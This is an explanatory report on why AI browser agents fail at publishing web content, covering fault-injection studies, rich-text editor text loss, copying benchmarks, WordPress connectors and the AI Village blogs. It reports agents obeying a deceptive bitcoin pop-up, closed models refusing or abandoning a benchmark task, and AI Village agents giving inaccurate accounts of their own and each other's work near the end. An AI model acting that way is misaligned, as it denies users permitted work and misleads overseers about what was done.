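Pages can also fail to load properly. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a program between the agent and the website that could delay pages, replace them with error messages or add pop-ups. This let them add faults to three existing benchmarks without changing them or the agents. One benchmark, WebArena, includes a forum and a content management system for a shop. The agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

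| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Server error |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| REAL | 17.0% | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| WebVoyager | 42.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% |

The agents often gave up after a network or server error, when a person would have reloaded the page. On WebArena, the average run fell from 12.6 steps to about 3. Telling the agents to refresh the page after temporary errors raised their success rate on WebArena to 7.1% with network errors and 9.0% with server errors. On REAL, the instruction helped slightly with server errors and not at all with network errors. The results for WebVoyager are unclear because the paper's detailed table shows an almost complete recovery from both faults, but its text reports a gain of only 0.25% for server errors.

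An agent can safely refresh a page while it is only reading. If an error appears after it presses "Publish", the site may already have stored the post, so the agent should look for it before trying again.

Kara and colleagues also delayed the scripts that make buttons work. Agents built on Playwright did noticeably worse once the delay exceeded 5 seconds, while the agent built on Selenium, another automation tool, coped with delays of up to 30 seconds. An agent's performance can therefore depend on how long its harness waits for a page, as well as on the choice of model.

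The agents generally handled harmless pop-ups that had a close button, but not a deceptive one that offered free bitcoin and had a large green "ACCEPT" button. GPT-4o clicked that button in 109 of 112 tasks, and the two other models clicked it in 97 and 110. The button led to an unrelated website, where some agents continued their tasks. One typed its laptop search into a prank site's search box. A publishing agent that did this could paste an unpublished article into a form on an unrelated website.

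These success rates are too old to describe current agents. In the 2026 journal version, Kara and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of agents recovering from faults. This raised its recovery rate by a relative 88.9%, so recovery depends at least partly on training.

### Which precautions help?

Rereading the page before each action prevents most errors that come from old screenshots and expired references, but it makes the work slower and more expensive because the agent can no longer send several actions at once. A reasonable compromise is to group harmless actions, such as filling in a subtitle and tags, and to reread the page before anything that saves, deletes or publishes. A pop-up can still open after the agent rereads the page but before it clicks, so the harness should also check at the moment of clicking that nothing covers the target.

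A harness that identifies its target by role and label, such as a button called "Save draft", won't press "Publish" just because the two buttons have swapped places. This method works badly for unlabelled icons and for lists with ten identical "Edit" links. It also fails when a site renames a button, but then the agent gets an error, which is better than clicking something similar. A correct label doesn't guarantee a harmless result, because some buttons publish without saying so. For example, "Update" on a live WordPress post makes the changes public immediately.

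Neither precaution stops an agent from pressing the right button in the wrong post, so the agent also has to check which item and account are open. NorthCUA has one tool that reads the current page's address and another that lists the open tabs. In WordPress, the address of the editing screen normally contains the post's number, so a harness can compare it with the intended number without relying on the model's reading of the page. The address seldom identifies the account, which the agent usually has to read from a menu or profile picture. Giving the agent a separate browser profile that is logged in to only one account is simpler.

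*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) proposes the more thorough change of replacing clicks with typed actions, which are named operations with defined inputs, such as "create draft" with a title and a body. It argues that a single click means little outside its page, so an agent has to combine many small operations, and small errors accumulate. An agent using "create draft" cannot put the article in the title field by missing a click. It could still give an "update post" operation the number of the wrong post, so the item still needs to be checked.

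## Why does text vanish or lose its formatting in a web editor?

Content can disappear or change on its way into a page without any error message, even when an agent clicks in the right field of the right post. This silent loss happens mostly in rich-text editors, which keep an internal document in memory and display a rendering of it on the screen. The site saves the internal document, so if the two differ, an agent may see a complete article while the site saves an incomplete one.

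### How an editor stores text

Many web editors use ProseMirror, an open-source toolkit, including the editor of the blogging site Hashnode. ProseMirror's own guide describes the internal document as a custom data structure, not a piece of HTML. The site's developers list the elements it may contain, such as paragraphs, headings and images, and specify where each may go. A short post might look like this inside the editor, in a simplified and invented example:

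```
heading, level 2: "Opening hours"
paragraph: "We open at " + "nine" (bold)
image: address of the file + alternative text
```

When somebody edits the post, the editor applies the change to this document and then updates the screen to match. But when somebody types, the browser puts the letters on the page first, and the editor then reads the changed part of the page and updates its document. If the editor cancels or alters the change, it also corrects the screen.

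Text can vanish when a program changes the page but the change never reaches the editor's internal document. In *How I Defeated ProseMirror*, the developer vesper_finch reports writing a product description directly into the code of a page on Gumroad, a site for selling digital products. The text appeared, then vanished the next time the editor redrew the page.

Formatting can also disappear because the editor doesn't allow it in that part of the document. An example in ProseMirror's guide allows bold and italics in paragraphs but not in headings. If an agent pastes a heading that contains an italic book title into an editor with these rules, the editor keeps the words but removes the italics. The editor is working as its developers intended, so it shows no error.

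### Why typed markdown stays as asterisks

An agent that types `**bold**` sends the editor eight separate characters. Nothing marks the asterisks as formatting, so by default the editor stores them as text. Cretzman describes this problem in *My Content Pipeline Broke on Day Two*. When he automated his posts, links came out as literal square brackets and bold text kept its asterisks, but typing "1." at the start of a line did start a numbered list.

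The list appeared because of an input rule, which changes the document when somebody types a certain pattern. For example, typing "> " at the start of a paragraph can turn it into a block quotation, according to ProseMirror's input-rule documentation on Deno's site. Ready-made rules also turn two hyphens into a long dash, three dots into a single ellipsis character and straight quotation marks into curly ones.

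After each typed character, the editor checks the text directly before the cursor. *Alternative inputrules implementation* explains that if this text matches a pattern, the standard ProseMirror plugin carries out the rule instead of inserting the last character. With a rule for arrows, for example, typing "-" and then ">" produces "→", and the ">" never enters the document.

Each site's developers choose which rules its editor uses. In Plate, another editor toolkit, no rule is active until developers add it, according to Plate's *Plugin Input Rules*. The same typed markdown can therefore become a list on one site and stay plain characters on another. Automatic numbering can also duplicate what an agent types. After "1." starts a list, the editor numbers the next line itself, so an agent that then types "2." may end up with two numbers.

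Pasted HTML usually converts properly because it labels its formatting explicitly and the editor has rules for parsing it. ProseMirror's basic rules, for instance, turn the HTML tags `em` and `i` and the style "italic" into emphasis. Cretzman solved his problem by converting the markdown to HTML and pasting it, as the Substack blogger did.

### The Hashnode case

In May 2026, Cohen described a severe case of silent loss in *My AI agent saved the first paragraph and the last*. Cohen maintains Safari MCP, a tool that lets AI agents control the Safari browser on a Mac. He had asked an agent to copy an article to Hashnode from dev.to, a site where programmers publish posts. The agent opened a new draft, put the markdown text into the editor and clicked the submit button.

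Hashnode saved only 446 of the 6,808 characters the tool sent. The draft contained the first paragraph (about 280 characters), 41 empty paragraphs and the last paragraph (about 166 characters). Both the call that filled in the text and the click had reported success.

Cohen first suspected a timing problem, because a scripted paste on X had once collided with the site's own updates. Deleting the editor's contents before pasting had fixed that, but it did not help on Hashnode. He then added a check between filling the editor and submitting the post. The full text was in the editor during the check but was gone about 100 milliseconds later, when the agent submitted the post.

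He next suspected markdown. Several paragraphs began with characters such as ">" or "#", which Hashnode's editor converts automatically. He put an invisible zero-width space in front of them to prevent the conversion, but Hashnode still saved 446 characters.

He then suspected that React, the library Hashnode uses to draw its pages, might have grouped his insertions together and applied only the first and last. He switched to a different type of input event and added short pauses, but Hashnode again saved 446 characters. By then he had spent four hours on the problem.

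Cohen finally read his own tool's code. For ProseMirror editors, the tool first looks for the editor's internal object and inserts the text through it. If it can't find the object, it inserts the text line by line, one character at a time. Cohen concluded that inserting the text this way had triggered Hashnode's input rules, and that one rule discarded the text whenever a paragraph began like a markdown command but did not form a valid one. Only the first and last paragraphs began with harmless characters.

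Cohen's tests fit this explanation badly. The zero-width space should have protected the paragraphs from the rules, but it didn't change the result. The explanation also requires trigger characters in all 41 paragraphs, but he saw them in "several". And if the rules had discarded each line as it arrived, the check before submission would not have found the full text. The timing fits better with an editor that redrew the page from an internal document missing the middle paragraphs, though Cohen's account doesn't explain why they never reached it.

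The fix seems to have worked anyway. After filling the editor, the tool now compares the number of characters in it with the number it sent. If less than 60% arrived, it clears the editor and reinserts the whole text as HTML in one operation. Cohen used the new version to copy his article about the bug to Hashnode, and all 41 paragraphs arrived.

The fix acts only when more than 40% of the text is missing, so it would miss smaller losses. If the original article had lost a third of its text, about 4,540 characters would have remained. That is above the minimum of about 4,085, so the agent would have submitted the incomplete article.

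The check also runs before the post is saved, the stage at which Cohen's earlier check had found nothing wrong. The replacement text loses its formatting because the tool wraps each block of markdown in paragraph tags without converting the markdown symbols. Unless the site converts it later, "## Results" appears as a paragraph that begins with two hash signs.

### Do editors reject text from automated tools?

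*MCP Browser Automation*, from Cohen's business, Achiya Automation, offers a more general explanation, that automation tools such as Playwright send artificial events and that editors deliberately refuse them. Both claims are too broad.

Every browser event, such as a click, a key press or a paste, carries a value called `isTrusted`. According to *Event: isTrusted property* in MDN, Mozilla's reference for web developers, the value is true if the browser generated the event and false if a script sent it with `dispatchEvent`.

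Browsers normally do nothing in response to an untrusted event. If a script sends an artificial press of the "a" key, the page's code can react to it, but the browser doesn't type an "a". Clicks are an exception for historical reasons, as Tapuska (2016) explained in *Intent to Ship* when Chrome adopted the rule. A script can therefore fail to enter any text but still click "Submit".

Many tools send their input differently. Chrome has a debugging interface that lets outside programs control it. In *simulating key presses*, a thread Semenzato began in 2018, Tapuska explained that key presses sent through this interface appear to come from the browser itself, whereas those from `dispatchEvent` are untrusted. According to Playwright, the tool produces trusted events through the browser's real input system. Anthropic lists Chrome's debugger permission as the one that allows Claude to control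 the browser.

Editors do accept some text from scripts. Cohen fixed the problem on Hashnode with a script that calls one of the browser's built-in editing commands, and the site's ProseMirror editor accepted the text. The developer vesper_finch used a similar command successfully on Gumroad.

A scripted paste can work in one editor and do nothing in another, because the result depends on the page's own code. According to W3C's *Clipboard API and events* (2021), a draft web standard, an artificial paste event does not put any text into the document, but it does trigger any code on the page that responds to pastes. That code can then use the data that came with the event, as Steen (2015) pointed out while the standard was under discussion. The ProseMirror code in *ProseMirror Architecture Guide* passes this data to the editor's paste function, and the quoted lines do not check whether the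 event is trusted.

Trusted input can fail too. In *Dispatch key events to fill an input field*, Bracha (2023) sent key presses through Chrome's debugging interface. They arrived as trusted, but the field stayed empty because he had sent the events for pressing and releasing the key, but not the one that inserts the letter. In May 2026, TheMapleBin (2026) fixed an agent tool with the opposite problem. The tool had included the letter in two events, so every character could appear twice.

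Achiya Automation also publishes failure rates for individual editors. Its summary gives an average for eight rich-text editors, but its table lists only seven, so the rates are not a sound basis for comparing editors.

### Five ways to put text into an editor

Agents and their harnesses insert text in several ways, and each preserves different things.

| Method | What it preserves | How it can fail |
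|---|---|---|
| Keystrokes, one character at a time | Plain text | Input rules alter it; the cursor moves to another field midway; long texts take a while |
| Form fill, the whole text at once | Plain text | The tool reports success but the editor stays empty |
| Scripted paste | Formatting, if the page's code accepts the HTML | Nothing happens, and the script gets no error |
| Real clipboard paste | Any formatting that the editor supports | The clipboard holds something else, or the paste goes to another window |
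| The editor's own interface | Everything the internal document can hold | The script can't find the interface, or a site update changes it |

Sending keystrokes comes closest to how a person enters text. Playwright's *Keyboard* describes one function that sends every key event for each character and another that inserts text without any key presses. Chrome gained a command like the second in 2018 to imitate emoji keyboards and similar input, according to Einbinder's *DevTools* (2018).

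An agent may not control how its harness enters text. According to Playwright's *Forms*, Playwright's typing tool for agents enters the whole text at once by default and types character by character only if the agent sets the "slowly" option. The same instruction to "type the article" can therefore trigger input rules in one harness but not in another.

Sources disagree about whether form-fill functions work in rich-text editors. Playwright's *Actions* says its `fill()` function works on the kind of editable page elements these editors use, and *Locator.fill() method*, from the similar library Puppeteer, also lists them as supported. But vesper_finch reports that Playwright's function doesn't work on them. Zac's *Why Playwright fill() silently fails on ProseMirror editors*, a post signed by an AI agent, describes a Reddit title field where `fill()` reported success but the character counter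 stayed at 0 out of 300.

Typing with real key events worked in both cases. Zac attributes the failure to ProseMirror responding only to the keyboard, but ProseMirror's guide contradicts this, so the cause remains unclear. The character counter was still a useful warning because it showed what the site had received rather than what the tool had sent.

A real clipboard paste is usually the best way to insert a formatted article. Its main risk is that it depends on which window and field are active. Achiya Automation describes another problem with editors inside dialog boxes, such as LinkedIn's. A tool that pastes through macOS has to bring the browser to the front, and the brief change of focus can close the dialog before the text arrives.

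A script can call the editor's own programming interface instead of imitating typing or pasting. In ProseMirror, it can change the internal document directly. Since version 1.30.0, it can also pass HTML to the editor's normal paste step, an option added after a request in *Pasting rich content with a custom context menu* on ProseMirror's forum. However, the harness needs separate code for each type of editor. If the site has a publishing API, the author can use that instead of the editor.

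### When old text stays behind

Text can also stay in the editor when it should be gone. In June 2026, a user of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reported this problem on OpenAI's forum in *Codex in-app browser X composer repeatedly fails with clipboard/editor state*. Codex was finding posts on X, drafting replies and placing them in the composer, the box where people write posts. The user edited and approved each reply before posting.

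After one or two replies, Codex often failed to fill in the next one. Sometimes it got an error that its virtual clipboard was not installed. At other times it got no error, but the composer held the old draft with the new one appended. Selecting everything and pressing delete did not reliably clear the composer.

The problem seemed more likely after the user had typed in the composer between two of Codex's actions. Opening a new tab sometimes helped, and restarting the browser session usually did. This is one user's report, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it suggests that an agent should start each post in a fresh editor and confirm that the editor is empty before inserting anything.

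The user's review kept the doubled replies off X. Cohen's length check would have let them through because it only detects missing text. A useful check needs both a minimum and a maximum length.

### Images, captions, tables and code

According to ProseMirror's guide, the internal document can store an image as the file's address and alternative text, the description that screen readers read aloud. If an agent pastes HTML that refers to a picture on the author's computer, the site may save an address that no reader can open. A picture hosted on another website will disappear from the post if that site removes it.

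Uploading an image file through the editor is safer than pasting the image. A site needs extra code to upload pasted images, according to the documentation of CKEditor, another widely used editor. Such code can break. In *Can not paste a single image from Word doc or local folder*, a developer reported that an update to ProseMirror had stopped his editor from inserting pasted images. A workflow that used to handle images correctly can therefore start losing them even if the author changes nothing.

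If the editor has a caption field, the caption belongs to the image and moves with it. Without one, a pasted caption usually becomes an ordinary paragraph below the picture, so it stays in the post even if the picture fails to upload.

Tables paste badly when the editor doesn't support them or the cursor is in the wrong place. A developer in *Control of paste insert point* complained that pasted HTML often ended up "all over the place" because the element at the cursor could not contain it. An agent should paste a table into an empty paragraph, outside any list or quotation. If the editor doesn't support tables, the cell contents may survive as a series of short paragraphs, and an agent that checks only the total length would miss the change.

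A single changed character can break code. If an agent types the command `git commit --amend` into an ordinary paragraph, a rule that turns two hyphens into a long dash changes it to `git commit —amend`, which doesn't work. Curly quotation marks also break code. ProseMirror lets developers specify whether a rule applies inside code, so the agent should create the code block first and then insert the code, preferably by pasting it.

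### Checking the saved post

The most reliable defence against silent loss is a read-back. After saving, the agent, or preferably a script, should reload the page and compare it with the intended content. Text in an open editor may never have reached the site, but reloading makes the editor rebuild its contents from the saved copy.

Cohen's tool compares the editor's text with the original markdown, which contains symbols and link addresses that should disappear when the editor converts them. The check has to be lenient, because an article with many long links could shrink considerably without losing a word. A better reference is the visible text extracted after converting the markdown to HTML, which should be almost identical to the editor's text.

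| What to compare | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The full text, ignoring differences in spacing | Missing, repeated or altered passages |
| The number of paragraphs that contain text | Empty or merged paragraphs |
| The wording and level of each heading | Headings that have become ordinary text |
| The text and address of each link | Missing links, or links to the wrong page |
| Each image, with its alternative text and caption | Failed uploads and misplaced captions |
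| The rows of each table and the exact text of each code block | Collapsed tables and altered commands |

Counting paragraphs can fail to reveal missing text. The broken Hashnode draft had 43 paragraphs, including empty ones, which was probably the correct number. Checking the length can also miss errors, since even a 1% tolerance would let 68 characters disappear from that article, enough to lose a short sentence or the word "not". The script has the complete original, so it can compare the words themselves. It can treat curly and straight quotation marks as equal in ordinary text, but not in code.

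Some formatting errors are purely visual, such as an image that is far too wide or a caption beside the wrong picture. To catch these, the agent has to scroll through the whole saved page and take screenshots. Gill and colleagues found that even the best agent they tested often got such layout wrong, so a person may need to check posts with many images.

A draft can also differ from the published page, because a site may filter the HTML again or apply a different design when it publishes. The script should repeat the comparison on the public page in a logged-out browser. An email newsletter can't be corrected after it goes out, so the author should first send himself a test copy and check it.

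## How can many items, or very long ones, be moved without errors?

An agent can transfer text to a website by retyping it or by moving it. When it retypes an article, the model reads the text and writes it again word by word, for example as input for a typing tool, so any word can change. When it moves an article, it uploads a file, pastes from the clipboard or runs a program that sends the text. The model then handles only the file's name, and the words stay the same unless the site's editor changes them.

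Suppose a company wants to transfer 40 posts of 1,500 words each, or 60,000 words. If the model retypes them and alters one word in 10,000, the new site will contain about six unwanted changes. About 34 of the posts would have no errors, so a person who checked five at random would find nothing wrong nearly half the time. To have a 95% chance of transferring all 40 posts unchanged, the model could alter no more than one word in about 1.2 million.

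### How accurately do models retype text?

The rate of one word in 10,000 is an assumption, and published tests mostly use harder material than blog posts. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models a long text and asked them to reproduce part of it exactly. The strongest model they tested was DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Text to copy | Exact copies by DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|
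| Clauses from contracts | 56% |
| Passages from scientific articles | 77% |
| Blocks of Python code | 97% |
| Long strings of random characters | 99% |

The model copied random characters almost perfectly, so spelling mistakes probably don't explain its trouble with contracts. In the contract task, it had to find several clauses by their headings, decide where each one ended and put them into a data file with the original line breaks. Asking an agent to copy a whole file is therefore probably safer than asking it to copy "the section on prices". The score for scientific articles may be too low. In the published example, the reference answer lacks a citation number that appears in the source, so an exact copy would count as wrong.

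Zhang and colleagues found that a model copying a passage may replace the right token (a word or piece of a word) with a plausible alternative, run on into the next passage, or stop too soon. In one case, a model left out the second sentence of a laboratory procedure, apparently because the full stop before it looked like the end of the passage. Developers can reduce these errors with extra training on copying tasks, which raised the average score of three small models from 52% to 91%.

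Repetition makes copying harder. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro by asking them to copy strings of two symbols and lists of 200 to 500 measurements, all with many repeated patterns. All three often failed, especially on longer inputs. The researchers think that a model copies partly by searching the source for the last few tokens it wrote, then writing whatever comes next. If those tokens occur several times, the model can continue from the wrong place.

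Ordinary prose is much less repetitive than this, but 40 product pages may all contain the same paragraph about delivery. A model that retypes all the pages in one go could finish that paragraph on one page and then continue with the text that follows it on a different page.

### Keeping the place in a long job

Bulk work often includes a small change to each item, such as a new category or a converted price. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested whether models can repeat such changes over a long run. The models had to solve sums, sort short lists of identifiers, replace codes with words from a dictionary, or rearrange a table.

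For the first three tasks, the researchers used three input formats: numbered lines in order, shuffled numbered lines that the model had to put back in order, and unnumbered lines in order. They also varied the difficulty and the length, which ranged from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, counting both input and output. For the longest documents, the model had to write about 61,000 tokens, or roughly 45,000 English words.

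The table shows what share of lines or table cells four of the models got exactly right, and how many of the longest documents had no errors.

| Model | Shortest documents | Longest documents | Longest documents fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.9% | 55.4% | 41 of 240 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 88.3% | 44.1% | 11 of 240 |
| Falcon-H1 34B | 71.9% | 3.6% | 0 of 240 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.1% | 13.8% | 0 of 240 |

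Across the seven models that completed the whole test, accuracy fell by a relative 62.8% between the shortest and the longest documents. Removing the line numbers reduced accuracy by 64% in the sorting task and 66% in the dictionary task. Models did better on shuffled lines with numbers than on ordered lines without them.

Part of this drop comes from the scoring. Without numbers, the grading program matches lines by position, so one missing line makes all the later ones count as wrong. Similarly, if an agent skipped one price while entering a column in order, every later price would end up in the wrong place. In the sorting task, models often wrote a correctly sorted list on the wrong line, so they could still sort but had lost their place.

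Willette and colleagues advise giving every item a stable ID, saving the output in chunks with those IDs, and splitting the work into small, simple pieces. For the 40 posts, the company could label the files "post-001" to "post-040" and have the agent handle a few at a time. The agent would record each finished ID in a file so it doesn't have to remember which posts it has finished.

The percentages don't predict how current agents would do. The researchers turned reasoning off or down to its lowest setting, but an agent in ordinary use can reason and run programs. They also left out closed models, because in trial runs these often refused the task, stopped early or asked for clarification.

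Older open models had similar trouble even when they only had to copy. Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 of them to copy lists of long decimal numbers into a program (*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*). The models copied every number in 41% of the runs with 100 numbers, but in none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500. In more than half of the runs with 500 numbers, the output contained none of them. The researchers recommend having the model plan the job and an ordinary program write out the data.

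### Editing the same document again and again

Errors also build up when a model keeps editing its own output. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of documents from 52 fields, including recipes, accounts and subtitles. Each edit came with an instruction that reversed it. For example, a model might split an account book into separate files by expense type, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original document, so the researchers could measure the damage without writing reference answers.

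Each of 19 models made ten such pairs of edits, or 20 edits, in a row. The scores of the best three show how closely the result matched the original, with 100 as a perfect match.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

These three models lost or corrupted about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. The damage was greater in longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000.

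Most of the damage came from a few bad edits. Pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and half of the runs with Claude Opus 4.6 had none. Comparing the document with the previous version after each edit would therefore reveal most of the damage early. Counting the items would not be enough, because the leading models mostly altered content rather than deleting it. For example, a recipe could keep all its ingredients but list 800 grams of butter instead of 200.

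Giving the models tools for reading files, writing files and running code lowered the final scores of all four models tested, with GPT-5.4's falling from 71.5 to 68.3. The tools let a model change one line and leave the rest alone, but GPT-5.4 still wrote out files itself in about half the cases. An author who wants the agent to move text rather than retype it should therefore say so.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with a deliberately simple harness, and says commercial systems can reduce the loss by checking their work. Python documents lost less than 1% on average. Newer models have since succeeded the leading ones in the test. *DocOps*, another 2026 benchmark, found a similar weakness in 210 document-editing tasks. Results fell substantially when agents had to keep track of more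 steps and preserve the document's structure.

Transferring a post once is much easier than editing it 20 times. The results matter more for a page that an agent updates every week, such as a price list or a schedule. The author can stop errors from accumulating by keeping a master copy outside the website. For each update, the agent changes only the relevant entries in that copy and publishes the page from it.

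### Which check catches which error?

A transfer can cause errors that don't show on any single page. The company has given each of its items an ID in the table.

| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped item | Post 17 is missing from the new site | Look for source IDs that have no published page |
| Duplicate | The agent restarts after a crash and publishes post 12 again | Look for IDs that occur twice |
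| Shifted rows | The agent skips one price, so each later product gets the next one's price | Compare every price with the source by ID |
| Value on the wrong record | One author's photo appears on another author's page | Compare every field with the source by ID |
| Early stop | The agent publishes 31 posts and finishes | Count the items and look for the last one |
| Altered text | A date in post 23 changes | Compare the full text with the source |
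| Text that runs on | Post 8 ends with the first paragraph of post 9 | Compare the full text with the source |

Counting the items is the easiest check, but it misses errors that cancel each other out. If an agent moving 40 posts skips post 17 and publishes post 12 twice, the site still has 40 posts. Comparing IDs catches both errors, but a product with the wrong price still has its ID, so the check also has to compare the values.

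A program should compare the published copy with the original, because a model that changes a word in a long text can miss the change when it checks its own work. For files that should arrive unchanged, such as PDFs, the program can compare checksums. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. Checksums don't work for posts, because the editor converts them, or for images that the site resizes.

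IDs also make restarting safer. If the site stores the ID with each post, for example in the post's web address, the agent can search for "post-012" before it creates anything.

If an editor corrects a post after the agent has read it, the agent could overwrite the correction with its older version. *RevGuard* (2026) addresses this problem in AI document editing by tying permission to write to a particular version of the document. A simpler precaution is to ask everyone not to edit the posts during the transfer.

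### Is the browser needed?

Many items, or very long ones, can often be moved without going through the editor. Many content management systems have an import tool that creates posts from a file, and WordPress also has an API. Connectors let an AI model call a site's functions, such as "create post", instead of clicking through the editor. They usually use a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

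| Route | Does the model retype the text? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Import tool | No, the site reads it from a file | A mistake in the file's format can affect every post |
| API, used by a script | No, the script reads it from files | Somebody has to write the script and provide a login |
| Connector | Usually, as the input of a function | The connector's functions may be limited or faulty |
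| Browser, with upload or clipboard | No | The paste can fail or go to the wrong place |
| Browser, with typing | Yes | Slow, and prone to both typing and copying errors |

A connector removes the risk of a misplaced click, but the model usually still writes the article into the function call and can change a word. A script that reads the files and sends them through the API avoids both problems. The agent can write the script, test it on one post and then run it on all 40. A faulty script will probably make the same mistake in every post, which is easier to notice than one altered word in a single post. Programs were also cheaper than the browser in Artificial Analysis's office tests.

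*Ostheimer Cockpit for WebMCP* (Ostheimer, 2026) describes a WordPress plugin that accepts images either as a web address or as Base64, which encodes a file as text. Base64 makes a file more than a third longer, so a one-megabyte photo becomes about 1.4 million characters. That is too much for a model to sensibly write out itself, and even a few wrong characters could spoil the image. The agent should therefore supply the image's address or have a program send the data.

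### Pages that offer functions to agents

WebMCP is a newer approach in which a web page offers functions to an agent in the browser. The agent uses the page the author is already logged in to, so the site needs no separate MCP server. Chrome for Developers (2026) gives the example of a complex form, where the site can specify whether a field needs a full name or separate first and last names, so the agent doesn't have to guess from the label.

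WebMCP is still experimental. Google opened a public trial in Chrome 149 in June 2026. According to *WebMCP in 2026* (Tiwari, 2026), the trial runs until version 156, the specification is a draft, not a standard, and Firefox and Safari have not committed to it. According to *Intent to Experiment*, Chrome's notice of the trial, site owners are expected to add the functions themselves, so WebMCP doesn't help on sites where they haven't.

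Some WordPress sites can already use WebMCP. Ostheimer's plugin lets an agent create drafts and submit them for review, but only a person can publish them. Respira (2026), which sells WordPress software, reports editing a page through WebMCP in ChatGPT's browser, approving the change and then undoing it. This vendor demonstration shows that the method can work, but not how often.

An earlier proposal has almost the same name. Perera (2025), in *webMCP*, suggested adding a file to each page that lists its buttons and fields and what they do. The agent reads this file instead of the page's full code, but it does not get new functions to call. Perera tested the idea on a WordPress site with 270 model calls, half of them using the file and half using the page's code:

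| Measure | Effect of the file |
|---|---|
| Tokens | 57% fewer |
| Cost | 45% lower |
| Response time | 25–37% shorter |
| Quality score | Up from 0.54 to 0.68 |

The trial covered a shop's checkout, a product review form and a contact form. None of these involves a long text, a rich-text editor or a choice between a draft and a live post, so the results are weak evidence of how well agents publish articles. The evidence on quality is also mixed. In Perera's larger test of 1,890 calls on other web tasks, quality fell slightly with the file, from 98.8% to 97.9%. The savings in tokens and cost were more consistent.

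### Where the direct routes fall short

Direct routes can also fail, as the change logs of WordPress plugins show. *Agent Abilities for MCP* (Amir, 2026) describes a connector with 153 functions, all switched off until the site's owner enables them. Until a fix in July 2026, the connector could publish a post live when an agent had asked for a draft. The agent's request was correct, so more accurate clicking or a better model would not have prevented the error. Early versions of Ostheimer's plugin could report success when a post's main image had failed to import.

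Both plugins had very few users, so these records show what can go wrong but not how often. They are a good reason to send one test post through a new connector and check it in a logged-out browser before sending the other 39.

Another fault in Amir's connector concerned the format of posts. WordPress stores an article as a series of blocks, such as paragraphs and headings. Each block has hidden comments that describe it and HTML that visitors see, and the two have to match. In this invented example, they don't:

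```
<!-- wp:heading {"level":3} -->
<h2>Opening hours</h2>
<!-- /wp:heading -->
```

The comment describes a level 3 heading, but the HTML contains a level 2 heading. Visitors would see a normal heading, but the next person to open the post in the editor would get a warning about invalid content. Amir fixed the connector to prevent such errors and added an optional setting that rejects bad markup.

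WordPress itself checks requests made through its Abilities API, the system Amir's connector is built on. According to the hosting company Kinsta, it runs a function only if the request fits the function's declared inputs. This can stop a request that lacks a required title, but not one whose article is missing a paragraph, because the shorter text still fits the declared inputs.

Credentials are a further risk. An agent can log in to WordPress with an Application Password, a separate password for programs. Amir warns that this password works for the whole site, limited only by its user's role, and that the restrictions in Amir's connector don't apply when a program uses the password outside the connector. With an administrator's password, a faulty script could delete pages or change settings. The connector also supports OAuth, where the owner approves access in the browser and the resulting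 permission works only for the connector.

Creating a separate user for the agent is safer. By default, a WordPress "Contributor" can write drafts but can't publish them or upload images. The next role up, "Author", can do both. A company whose posts contain pictures may therefore have to upload them itself or give the agent more permissions than it needs.

Some sites have no API, import tool or connector, or have one that omits a setting the author needs, so the agent still has to use the browser for at least part of the job. The agent also needs the browser to check the layout, which an API doesn't show. For a large transfer, a script can send the posts as drafts, and the agent can then check each one in the browser.

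## Why do agents publish things that are not true?

An agent can enter all its text in the right place on a page and still publish something false. Sometimes it invents facts, sources, figures or events. At other times it misreads a page or repeats another agent's mistake, and publishes the result as fact.

The AI Village provides a long public record of such errors. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, has run it since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access and a Google workspace, and the agents share a group chat. The staff set a new goal every few weeks, and the agents pursue it mostly on their own.

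On 17 November 2025, the staff told the agents to start Substack blogs. In their message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), they let each agent write on any topic and asked it to respond to other bloggers and build an audience, but did not mention checking facts.

The agents know their own past mainly from notes. Kozobarich explains in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the harness starts each session by giving the agent its goal, recent chat messages and its memory file. After 40 actions, the agent decides what to add to the file, and when the file gets too long, it writes a shorter version. An agent that answered a reader's comment in one session may therefore have only a line about it in the next, or nothing.

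### One comment and three mistaken agents

On 26 November, a subscriber named Zack M. Davis commented on a post by Claude Opus 4.5, asking whether a model trained to follow instructions might be too gullible for long tasks among other agents. Opus 4.5 replied the next morning and told the other agents in the group chat about the comment.

At 10:41, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer Davis's comment, which it wrongly thought was on its own blog. It searched its four posts and, at 10:54, correctly told the group that the comment didn't appear to exist on any of them. But it also called the matter a "false completion", a report that work was finished when nobody had done it, which cast doubt on Opus 4.5's reply.

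Opus 4.5 pointed out that the comment would be on its own post and went to check. Substack showed a comment icon with the number 1 beside it, but clicking the icon opened an empty reply form instead of the existing reply. Opus 4.5 concluded that it had never replied, told the others that it had hallucinated, and posted a second reply. It then opened the post's main page and saw both replies.

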